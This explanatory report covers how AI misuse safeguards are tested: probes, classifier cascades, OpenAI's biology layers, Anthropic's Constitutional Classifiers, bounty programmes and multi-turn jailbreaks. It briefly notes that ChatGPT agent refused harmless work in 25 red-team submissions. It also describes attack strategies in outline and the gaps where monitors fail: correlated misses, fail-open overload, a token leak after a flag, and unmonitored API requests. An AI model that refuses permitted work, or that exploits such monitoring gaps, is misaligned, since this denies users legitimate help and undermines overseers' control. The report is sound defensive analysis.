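Real inputs can differ from training data in more than length. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested probes on kinds of attack absent from the training data. They used 13 public collections of prompts and three openly available models, each time leaving one collection out of training and testing on it. One earlier study they cite found that probes could score above 98% on familiar data by learning trigger words, then fail on new data. In another, classifiers lost 8 to 16 points of ROC AUC, the ranking score, when tested on an unfamiliar collection.

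David and Fomin recovered part of such a loss by adding a short instruction after the user's message that told the model to classify the message. This raised ROC AUC by up to about 4 points and helped in 22 of 27 combinations of model and collection. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved the ranking about as much as asking it to choose between "malicious" and "benign", so the gain does not show that the probe had learned to recognise harm.

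Their averages could also hide a large drop on a single collection. On one model, an instruction to read the message carefully changed the average by less than half a point but lowered the score on one collection from 83 to 63.

Prompted classifiers draw on broader knowledge than probes, but in the Gemini tests, how well they detected long attacks depended heavily on the model. With the same prompt, Flash missed a smaller share of long attacks than of short ones, while the smaller Flash-Lite missed almost five times as large a share. The Google DeepMind researchers also tried eight other prompts. Some produced fewer misses than the original and others fewer false alarms, but none produced fewer of both.

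A model can also assess the whole of its own conversation with a user. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has its Claude models do this after each reply. At a false alarm rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of those with high priority. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count misuse that both missed. But Zhang and colleagues report that, since June 2026, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

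### Single prompts and whole conversations

Tests of the models themselves have a similar problem. Many safety tests send a model one harmful request and record whether it refuses. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) argues that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. It warns that "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

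Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each of the user's questions might look harmless alone, but together they show an intention to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to what the tested model says, so that the conversation can develop differently each time.

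Other tests suggest that attacks succeed much more often over a conversation than in a single prompt. Cisco, which sells security products, found that single-prompt attacks succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model, and multi-turn attacks between 7.89% and 88.30%. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, tested AI agents on 176 harmful tasks with an automated attacker that split each task into innocent-looking steps. Petersen's *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* reports that some models completed about twice as many harmful tasks as they did in single-prompt tests.

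Part of this increase may come from persistence, since an attacker with several turns also gets several attempts. But Cisco found that the models ranked differently in the two kinds of test, so single-prompt tests did not reliably show which models were safer over several turns. The ranking would have stayed the same if persistence were the whole explanation and affected every model equally.

Under Anthropic's method, a model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point in the conversation. This makes sense because one harmful answer may be all the user needs. But, as with a maximum-based probe, the result then depends on the conversation's length. If a model has a 2% chance of responding badly at each turn, independently of the other turns, it fails 2% of one-turn conversations and about 33% of twenty-turn ones.

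Developers often use another AI model to grade the replies, and its mistakes accumulate in the same way. Business Standard notes that such graders can overlook harmful content or disagree with human judgement. A grader that wrongly marks 1% of acceptable replies as harmful would fail about 18% of twenty-turn conversations in which every reply was acceptable. Developers therefore need to check the grader on whole conversations of realistic length, as well as on single replies.

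## OpenAI's layered biology safeguards: testing the parts and testing the whole

The cascade in the Gemini tests had two layers, a probe and a language model. OpenAI put four layers around ChatGPT agent, a model released in July 2025 that browses websites, runs code and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but rated it "High" in biology as a precaution. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI calling it the first model the company had classified that way. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports tests of the individual safeguards and of the whole product.

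### Four layers around one model

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT agent for help with laboratory work on a dangerous virus. OpenAI's first layer is refusal training, which trains the model to refuse all help with weapons and to keep its answers too general to act on when a topic is dual-use (useful for both medicine and weapons). If the model answers anyway, a fast classifier checks whether the text is about biology. If it is, a second model, the reasoning monitor, sorts the answer into a category from OpenAI's list of biological threats, and the system blocks the dangerous categories. Both checks also cover the user's messages and the agent's calls to outside tools. Last, automated systems and human reviewers search conversations to find and ban people trying to create a biological threat.

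OpenAI expects that anyone building a weapon would need the model's help for weeks or months. The company therefore worries less about one harmful answer getting through than about a universal jailbreak, which an attacker could reuse for many requests. The long timeline also means that a ban can still prevent harm days after the first harmful answer.

### What the tests of the parts measured

| Safeguard | Test examples | Error |
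|---|---|---:|
| Refusal training | Hard prompts from red teamers with biosafety-related doctorates | 12.1% answered unsafely |
| Refusal training | Adversarial prompts resembling real traffic | 3.1% answered unsafely |
| Topic classifier | A mix resembling real traffic | 4.0% of biology content missed |
| Reasoning monitor | Jailbreaks that beat an earlier version, and borderline cases | 16.2% of dangerous content missed |

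Both checks also raised many false alarms. About 26% of what the topic classifier flagged was not biology, which does little harm because the monitor then checks that content. About 35% of what the monitor flagged on its difficult test set was acceptable, and in use each such error would withhold a legitimate answer. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to catch more of the dangerous content.

Multiplying these figures does not give a reliable estimate of how often unsafe answers would reach the user, because they come from three different sets of examples. The classifier's score comes from ordinary biology content, and the monitor's from cases chosen because they were hard. If the figures could be multiplied, the classifier (96.0%) and the monitor (83.8%) would together catch 80.4% of unsafe answers and miss 19.6%. Since the model answers 12.1% of hard prompts unsafely, about 2.4% of hard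 prompts would then lead to an unsafe answer reaching the user. Even on a single set of examples, the multiplication would be right only under a condition that OpenAI's separate tests could not check.

### How errors combine

In a hypothetical example, one check catches 90% of harmful cases, another catches 84%, and their errors are independent. In a cascade, the second check runs only on what the first has flagged, so the system stops a harmful case only if both checks catch it, which happens in 0.90 × 0.84, or about 76%, of cases. In a parallel arrangement, both checks run on everything and either can block, so a harmful case gets through only if both miss it, which happens in 0.10 × 0.16, or 1.6%, of cases.

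Without independence, the same two checks can produce quite different results:

| How the misses overlap | Caught in a cascade | Missed in parallel |
|---|---:|---:|
| They never miss the same case | 74% | 0% |
| Their misses are independent | 75.6% | 1.6% |
| The second misses everything the first misses | 84% | 10% |

When two checks miss the same cases, the overlap undermines a parallel arrangement but helps somewhat in a cascade, because the cases the first check fails to pass on are ones the second would have missed anyway.

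Developers still build cascades, despite the lower catch rate, because cascades raise few false alarms and take little compute. If the invented checks wrongly flag 5% and 2% of harmless cases, independently of each other, the cascade wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless cases and the parallel arrangement blocks 6.9%. The cascade's second check, which takes more compute than the first, runs only on the small share of traffic that the first one flags.

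OpenAI's system mixes the two arrangements. The classifier and the monitor form a cascade, which works in parallel with the model's own refusals. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and the cascade catches 76% of harmful answers overall. If that rate holds for the 100 requests the model answers, 24 answers get through. But Karne's monitors caught a smaller share of the requests a model answers than of those it refuses. If the cascade catches only 40 of the 100, 60 get through.

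### Measuring whether layers fail together

To find out, a tester has to run both safeguards on the same harmful examples and count how many both miss. Suppose the parallel checks above each see the same 1,000 attacks. The first misses 100 and the second misses 160. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 16 of the same attacks. If the tester counts 60, the combined miss rate is 6%, almost four times the expected 1.6%. The second check misses 60% of the attacks that got past the first, but only 11% of those the first caught. The correlation between the two kinds of miss is about 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means both always miss the same cases.

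This takes many more examples than measuring each check separately. With 100 attacks and a true joint miss rate of 1.6%, a tester would see no joint misses about one time in five.

Misses can also be correlated simply because some attacks are harder than others. Suppose half the attacks in a test are plain and half are disguised. One check misses 1% of the plain attacks and 19% of the disguised ones, and the other misses 2% and 30%. Their average miss rates are still 10% and 16%. Even if their errors are independent within each half, the joint miss rate is 2.9% instead of 1.6%, and an attacker who uses only disguised requests gets through 5.7% of the time. A developer therefore needs the joint miss rate for each kind of attack.

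OpenAI has tried to keep its layers from making the same mistakes. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it trained the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Separate training removes one cause of shared mistakes, but others can remain. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used the same list of threats to train the model and to build the monitors. If such a list puts a dangerous topic in the wrong category, both layers let it through even though they are working as designed. Developers need to measure whether separate training is enough, and Anthropic has published a measured correlation between classifiers of its own.

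### What testers found in the assembled product

Before releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gave 16 red teamers with biosafety-related doctorates a working version with refusal training and early forms of the monitors. They submitted 110 sets of conversations they considered unsafe and flagged 69 more for review, including 25 in which the agent had refused harmless work. Of the 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. The company either patched each of these before release or manually reviewed it and decided that its policy allowed the content. The counts don't give a miss rate, because testers reported what they judged worth reporting and left out failed attempts.

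More seriously, AISI identified seven universal attacks over four rounds of attack and repair. The rounds began on an older model with earlier safeguards, but all seven attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give AISI the updated system for further testing. AISI could read OpenAI's policy text and the monitors' reasoning, which made the attacks easier to find than they would have been for an outsider.

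A miss rate could not have revealed these attacks. If 20 of 1,000 test attacks succeed, the rate is 2% whether the 20 are unrelated flukes or versions of one strategy that works nearly every time. Only the strategy gives an attacker the months of dependable help that OpenAI's threat model is about. If nobody thought to include the strategy in the test set, it doesn't affect the rate at all.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested the agent for 40 hours over two weeks. It found three partial vulnerabilities that each got past some layers but not all. It also noted that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring might defeat much of the rest. Still, FAR.AI judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested comparably.

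One weakness came from the product's design. ChatGPT agent displays a running summary of its work, where a user could briefly see forbidden information before the system blocked the final answer. A test that scored only the monitor's decision would have counted such a case as a success, because the decision itself was right. OpenAI left this risk in place because it thought the summaries were unlikely to contain enough detail to be dangerous.

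OpenAI tested account enforcement by sending two days of the red teamers' traffic through its review process. The process queued every active red teamer for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This is encouraging, but red teamers attack all day, and someone who asks one careful question a week among ordinary homework questions would be much harder to notice. The result also doesn't show how many innocent users the process would flag.

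Another test measured whether novices could get useful help from the protected product. Contractors with science or engineering backgrounds outside biology took 60-minute quizzes about producing two dangerous biological agents, with and without ChatGPT agent. On one quiz, average scores were 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, they were 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect and did not find one. With groups of 33 to 48 people, the study could have missed a smaller benefit.

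OpenAI cites this result as its reason for thinking users cannot assemble dangerous knowledge bit by bit over several sessions. The quiz seems too small a test to support that conclusion, because it involved only an hour of questions and, by the company's own account, a real attacker would keep trying for weeks or months.

### From ChatGPT agent to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI kept the general design in later models. It also treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes an overall safety approach similar to that of earlier models in the series. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI cautioned that results in system cards come from offline evaluations, not live use, unless the card notes otherwise.

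Astra has the same two tiers, but the first now contains several topic classifiers, some of which read the model's activations. If any classifier flags content, the system sends it to the reasoning monitor, so the classifiers run in parallel within a cascade. In higher-risk uses, activation classifiers can also pause a reply while the model is writing it, until a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI can also switch the model to stricter refusals for users it has flagged as high-risk, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains.

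Astra scores far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though its scores vary depending on who wrote the test. The last two rows of the table come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested both models with their safeguards on.

| Test | What OpenAI or SecureBio tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Severe biology requests handled safely | Model alone | 94.3% | 99.8% |
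| Dual-use biology requests handled safely | Model alone | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Severe biology jailbreaks resisted | Model alone | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| SecureBio's harmful requests refused | With safeguards | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio's harmless requests allowed | With safeguards | 99% | 95.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the same refusal training in two tests, but it handled 94.3% of severe requests safely in one and resisted only 10.3% of attacks in the other. The second figure is low partly because OpenAI had attacker models write those prompts specifically to defeat its earlier models. Astra's score of 98.2% may overstate its robustness, because only half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training.

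Astra with its safeguards refused a smaller share of SecureBio's requests than the model alone refused of OpenAI's. Adding safeguards should not make a system refuse fewer of the same requests, so most of the gap presumably comes from differences in the requests and in who decided which ones should be refused. SecureBio has also noted that answers counted as non-refusals can vary a lot in how dangerous they are. The comparison is still uncomfortable for a developer, because it means a score of 97% or more depends on the developer's own idea of what to refuse.

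Four private red-teaming firms also attacked Astra with its safeguards on. They could see which stage had blocked an attempt, so they could find weak points more easily than ordinary users could. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model able to do the task well. OpenAI's own automated searches found new cybersecurity jailbreaks, and the company added defences against them. It also reran old attacks, including biological ones, and found no material loss of protection.

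### Mechanism tests and end-to-end tests in SAFESHIELD

The OpenAI documents don't show the effect of removing one layer and changing nothing else. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) tested this in *SAFESHIELD* with a small, openly available language model. Their system checks each request, chooses how to handle it, looks up supporting documents if needed, and checks the answer before delivering it.

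Tested alone, the filtering blocked 88.0% of 200 harmful prompts and allowed 89.5% of 200 harmless ones. The researchers also ran the complete system on 600 more varied scenarios, and it handled 83% of them correctly. It was correct on 81% of harmful or adversarial requests, but only 70% of cases that depended on judging whether an answer was acceptable. The two tests used different examples, some of which the researchers had rewritten as multi-turn or disguised requests, so the drop cannot be attributed solely to combining the parts.

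Their removal experiment on 400 harmful prompts comes closer to doing so:

| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| Neither | 66 |
| Answer check only | 27 |
| Request check only | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

The answer check cut successful attacks by more than half when used alone, but it made no difference when added to the request check. It may still help when a harmless-looking request leads to a harmful answer, but this test had few such cases. Only one successful attack remained, which is far too few to show whether the two checks tend to miss the same attacks.

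The same system let 0.25% of attacks succeed in this test but mishandled 19% of harmful or adversarial requests in the larger suite. The two tests score success differently, but anyone who saw only the first result would have expected a much safer system.

Zhou and colleagues also broke the connections between checks without changing the checks themselves. In one version, the request check still made and recorded its decisions, but a rejection no longer stopped the request. The share of harmful requests the system intercepted fell from 81.5% to 54.0%. The intact version was right in 62 of the 70 cases where only one version was right, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. In another version, the answer check no longer received the documents behind an answer. Its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, mostly because it blocked far more answers. Testing either check in isolation would have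 given the same score before and after the connection broke.

OpenAI's products have similar gaps. Astra's misalignment monitor, which checks for the model acting outside its instructions, can normally pause a conversation. But it cannot link some requests from one of OpenAI's programming interfaces into a conversation, so for those requests it can raise an alert but not pause anything.

### Checks lost under load

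A safeguard can also fail because it never runs. If a monitor's servers are too busy to check an answer in time, the system has to either deliver the answer unchecked or withhold it. Engineers call the first choice failing open and the second failing closed. Failing closed is safer but blocks many answers whenever traffic peaks, so a developer may be tempted to fail open.

Suppose a monitor catches 84% of harmful answers when it runs, but at busy times the system skips 20% of checks and lets the unchecked answers through. The monitor then catches about 67% of harmful answers at those times. Even an answer that it would always catch when running has an 89% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts, because the system skips checks regardless of an answer's content.

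Overload can also disable several layers at once. Two independent parallel checks that miss 10% and 16% have a joint miss rate of 1.6%. If overload disables both for the same 5% of requests, the joint rate rises to about 6.5%, and measuring accuracy only on completed checks leaves out nearly all of the increase.

The SAFESHIELD experiments suggest that losing one check can strain the others. With the request check on, the system took an average of 297 milliseconds to handle a harmful prompt, because it rejected most of them immediately. Without it, the average was 4,008 milliseconds, because many more prompts reached the language model and the answer check. So if a request check stops working during a traffic peak, the later stages get more work when they are already busiest.

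For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reported "system reliability" above 99.9% for both the topic classifier and the reasoning monitor. If that is the share of requests on which each check ran, skipped checks were a much smaller problem than the 16.2% of hard cases the monitor missed. But the figure would have to hold at peak traffic as well as on average. A developer can test this by sending realistic volumes of traffic through the whole system and counting the answers delivered without a verdict, which can't be measured by testing one example at a time.

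## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: from fixed test sets to live traffic

Anthropic has published results from nearly every stage of testing its Constitutional Classifiers, which block questions and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company has run them against fixed sets of attacks, paid outsiders to try to break them, held a public contest and silently tested a new version on a month of real traffic. It has also disclosed that the classifiers did not run on one part of its traffic for eleven months.

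### Training a classifier from written rules

The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of what a classifier should block and allow. The chemical weapons list in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), for example, forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals but allows explanations of household chemicals and high-school chemistry.

To turn the list into training data, the researchers use a language model without refusal training to write questions for each category and then answer them, and they filter out any refusals. To get more examples, they translate and reword these, recast some in the style of known jailbreaks, and use a model to generate new attacks. They also add ordinary harmless text.

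They then train two language models as classifiers on the labelled examples. The input classifier reads the user's message. The output classifier reads the answer as the guarded model writes it, and can stop the answer partway through.

If a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate fresh examples without waiting for real attacks. But the classifiers are trained mostly on attacks simulated by a language model, which may differ from real ones, so testing against real people is very important.

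### The version that people attacked and the version proposed for use

In its first bounty programme, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They received ten forbidden questions and looked for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten. The top prize was $15,000. A language model graded each answer against a checklist of facts drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted if its score was at least half that of the unprotected model's answer.

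Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% range 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. Some of the best reports succeeded more by exploiting the grader than by getting past the classifiers. Participants had reworded questions until they were almost harmless, or had drawn out very long answers that earned points through length.

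The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. This high refusal rate probably helped it resist attacks in the bounty, because disguising a harmful request as an ordinary one does little to help an attacker when the system refuses almost half of ordinary requests too.

Sharma and colleagues then took a random tenth of the prompts from the programme and ran them against several levels of protection:

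| Protection | Attack prompts that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the model without safety training gave a harmful answer to only 16% of the prompts, probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of a question while trying to get it past the classifiers. Still, every row uses the same prompts, so the classifiers stopped most of what refusal training let through.

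Anthropic proposed a different system for deployment. An improved version for the same weapons let through even fewer of the sampled prompts and refused only about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, cut the success rate of machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

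Human attackers had not targeted either of these versions. The people who wrote the sampled prompts were trying to beat the prototype, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the results for the improved version may not be representative. The paper therefore reports thousands of hours of human attacks on the prototype, which was not practical to use, but only results from fixed test sets for the usable versions.

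### The public demonstration

Anthropic began to fill that gap in February 2025 with a seven-day public contest that had eight questions on chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another's was a borderline case.

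If the contest had closed after five days, Anthropic could truthfully have reported that nobody had passed all eight levels. The fixed test had not exposed a weakness either. It used ten chemical-weapons questions, and Sharma and colleagues found that no single way of transforming them got answers to all ten. They took this to suggest protection against universal jailbreaks.

Anthropic points out that its contest was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a live service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses. However, a real attacker can take longer than a week.

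Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the bounty's goal was a single universal jailbreak. He thought an attack that worked on some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic set that goal, as OpenAI did, because someone making a weapon needs help with many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6%.

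That calculation assumes an attacker who needs help with every step and gets one try at each. Someone who already knows eight of the ten steps has a 36% chance of getting the other two on the first try, and can ask again after a refusal. So how much a partial jailbreak matters depends on who is using it. Anthropic's later paper also counts some partial successes.

### Four systems and their vulnerabilities

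*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) compares Anthropic's current implementation of the original design with three successors. Further testing had found attacks in which the question and the answer each looked harmless alone but were harmful when read together. These attacks also made the model perform worse. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. But the gap between the two scores suggested that attackers could find other attacks that reduced performance less.

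The second system therefore uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It took about 50% more compute to run. The third is a cascade of a smaller classifier and a larger one. The fourth uses a probe as the first stage, then judges the exchanges the probe passes on by a weighted average of the probe's score and a classifier's.

A "high-risk vulnerability" in the table is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

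| System | Vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

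The savings in computing are large and easy to verify. The researchers also had evidence for why adding a probe might improve robustness, because they had measured whether it made the same errors as a classifier. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less closely with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, even though all three had learned from similar data. The probe and a classifier together also let through fewer attacks than either did alone.

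A correlation between scores does not measure the joint miss rate. The researchers also cut off the recorded exchanges at 20,000 tokens, and the Gemini results are a reason not to assume that a probe tested at that length works on a text fifty times as long.

### Whether one vulnerability is better than five

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the fourth system showed the strongest robustness of all, partly because its rate of vulnerabilities was the lowest. A simple check, which is not in their paper, shows how little the last comparison can support. If the fourth system were exactly as easy to break as the third, the number of vulnerabilities to expect in its 198,000 queries would be

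λ = 198,000 × 5 / 569,000 ≈ 1.74.

The Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing k events when rare events occur independently at a constant rate:

P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

With λ at 1.74, the probability of finding no vulnerabilities is about 18%, and of finding exactly one about 31%. Testers would therefore find one or none nearly half the time even if the new system were no better than the old one. Finding one is no evidence that the new system is better, and even finding none would have been weak evidence.

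By the same method, the original design would be expected to have 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with a 12% chance of one or fewer, so this evidence of improvement is suggestive at best. The evidence is stronger for the successors taken together, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the original. If all four systems were equally robust, the successors would do at least this much better than the original less than 5% of the time. Moving to classifiers that read the whole exchange therefore probably helped, but the counts aren't enough to rank the three systems that use them.

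Even this assumes that the queries are roughly independent trials, which they are not. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the fourth system, or about half a minute per query, and many queries were presumably small changes to the previous one. One promising idea may give a tester several successes in a row, while testers without one may send thousands of queries that are unlikely to work.

Anthropic also changed the rules before testing the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with grading checklists, and raised the top prize to $35,000. These changes should have made attackers more effective. But Anthropic also replaced the credits participants had previously used with free access, which may have encouraged more careless queries. Such queries would lower the rate of vulnerabilities per query even if the classifiers were no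 better.

The time attackers needed is not conclusive either. The single vulnerability in the fourth system took 30 hours to find, which the researchers note was the longest "minimum discovery time" of the four. However, a system with thirteen discoveries will usually have a shorter minimum than a system with one, even if the two are equally hard to break. The five discoveries against the third system took 33 hours on average, longer than the one discovery against the fourth.

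### Why fixed attack sets flatter a defence

Counting the vulnerabilities people find when trying to win money is still a much better test than replaying recorded attacks. If a defence blocks 995 of 1,000 recorded attacks, an attacker can work out what the other five have in common and write every new request the same way.

Recorded attacks are also out of date, because attackers wrote them to beat an earlier defence and the developer has usually studied them since, or trained on others like them. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier research finding that attackers typically develop new methods against defences that used to work. They excluded from their fixed set every tester whose attacks had been used in training, which removed the classifiers' most obvious advantage, but the remaining attackers still could not respond to the new classifiers.

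For this reason, they recommend regular human red teaming and warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests may overfit their safeguards to a limited set of cases. Fixed sets remain useful for quick comparisons during development, because a new version that does worse than the old one on the same 7,000 exchanges probably has a problem.

A bounty programme lets attackers adapt, but its result depends on who takes part, what they can win and how long they keep trying. No participant in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the programme found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. The participants' failure to find a universal jailbreak therefore did not mean that none existed.

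The fourth system's bounty also ended without a universal jailbreak, but the experience with the third is a good reason to be cautious about that result.

Government testers at AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found universal jailbreaks while testing several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Anthropic changed the design as a result. In February 2026, AISI announced a fully automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks, and said it believed this was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

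Anthropic has since built an automated attacker. In October 2026, the company compared it with the people who had entered its bounties on biological weapons between April and September. The comparison paired each of eight questions with each of three generations of classifiers that Anthropic had used in production. The automated attacker beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

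This result shows that months of bounty work had missed better attacks. The classifiers may not have failed in all 24 cases, though, because an attack can beat the best human entry without getting a complete answer. A developer should check whether a stronger attacker, human or automated, gets further with the same questions before treating a bounty that turned up few or no successful attacks as evidence that a safeguard works.

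### A month of shadow deployment

Anthropic ran the fourth system in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 to measure how often it would interrupt ordinary users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received, so the complete system flagged 0.05% of traffic. At those rates, 10 million exchanges would lead to about 550,000 extra checks and 5,000 refusals.

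The researchers used a small test to predict refusal rates in production. They set their classifiers' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. In production, the four systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073%, so the predicted rate was 1.4 to 2.8 times the actual rate.

This is a fairly good prediction for a safeguard, and the error was in the harmless direction. For the two-stage cascade, part of the gap arose because the researchers set the larger classifier to 0.1% when it ran alone, and adding a first stage can only reduce the number of exchanges that reach that classifier. But the WildChat results could not be used to predict which system would refuse least. The first two systems had the same 0.1% target, and one refused almost twice as much real traffic as the other.

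The size of the drop to a 0.05% refusal rate depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but that figure came from a different classifier, a list of rules limited to chemical weapons, and a sample of only 5,000 conversations, in which the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. Anthropic's current implementation of the original design had a refusal rate of 0.073% in production, and the final system's rate is about a third lower. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both had lower refusal rates than the final system.

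Anthropic also calls 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The difference is small in practice. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, as in the earlier base-rate example, only 1 in 50 refusals would involve harmful content, even if the system caught every harmful exchange.

Nobody had labelled the month of live traffic, so it could not show how many of the 99.95% of exchanges that the system let through were harmful. A bounty programme can reveal harmful exchanges that the system misses, but not how often it wrongly flags ordinary users.

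### Gaps and repairs in live use

Both kinds of test also assume that the classifiers are running. During the first bounty, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues later listed such bugs among their main lessons, because an infrastructure error can defeat the safeguard as effectively as a jailbreak.

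In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a much larger gap in a risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms used by people it pays to talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company had not noticed the gap earlier.

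These platforms are not open to the public, so the risk was lower than it would have been on Claude.ai. Still, even a routine count of flags for each source of traffic could have exposed the gap. At the refusal rates in Anthropic's paper, 133 million ordinary exchanges would produce between 48,000 and 97,000 flags, whereas the count for this traffic would have been zero.

After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around its cybersecurity classifiers. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities that the safeguards should have kept it from discussing, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, AISI, the US government and private testers had already spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend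 access to Fable 5*.

The US government responded on 12 June with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. It argued that the bypass was narrow and that weaker models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past the boundary would reach only this "safety margin". Anthropic says the bypass reached only that margin.

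The tests had focused mainly on universal jailbreaks, but a partial one led to the product being taken off the market for more than two weeks. Willison's objection to the first bounty applies here, although the government's reaction caused the damage and there is no sign that anyone used the jailbreak in an attack. Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreak severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the group also wants a standard definition of a universal jailbreak.

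Before restoring access, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block whatever an attacker tries next. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

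Fable 5's biology safeguards followed a similar course without the interruption. Anthropic launched the model with a very broad biology classifier because a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Over the following weeks, Anthropic took advice from outside experts and rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow more legitimate uses.

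## Forecasting rare failures from a small number of test queries

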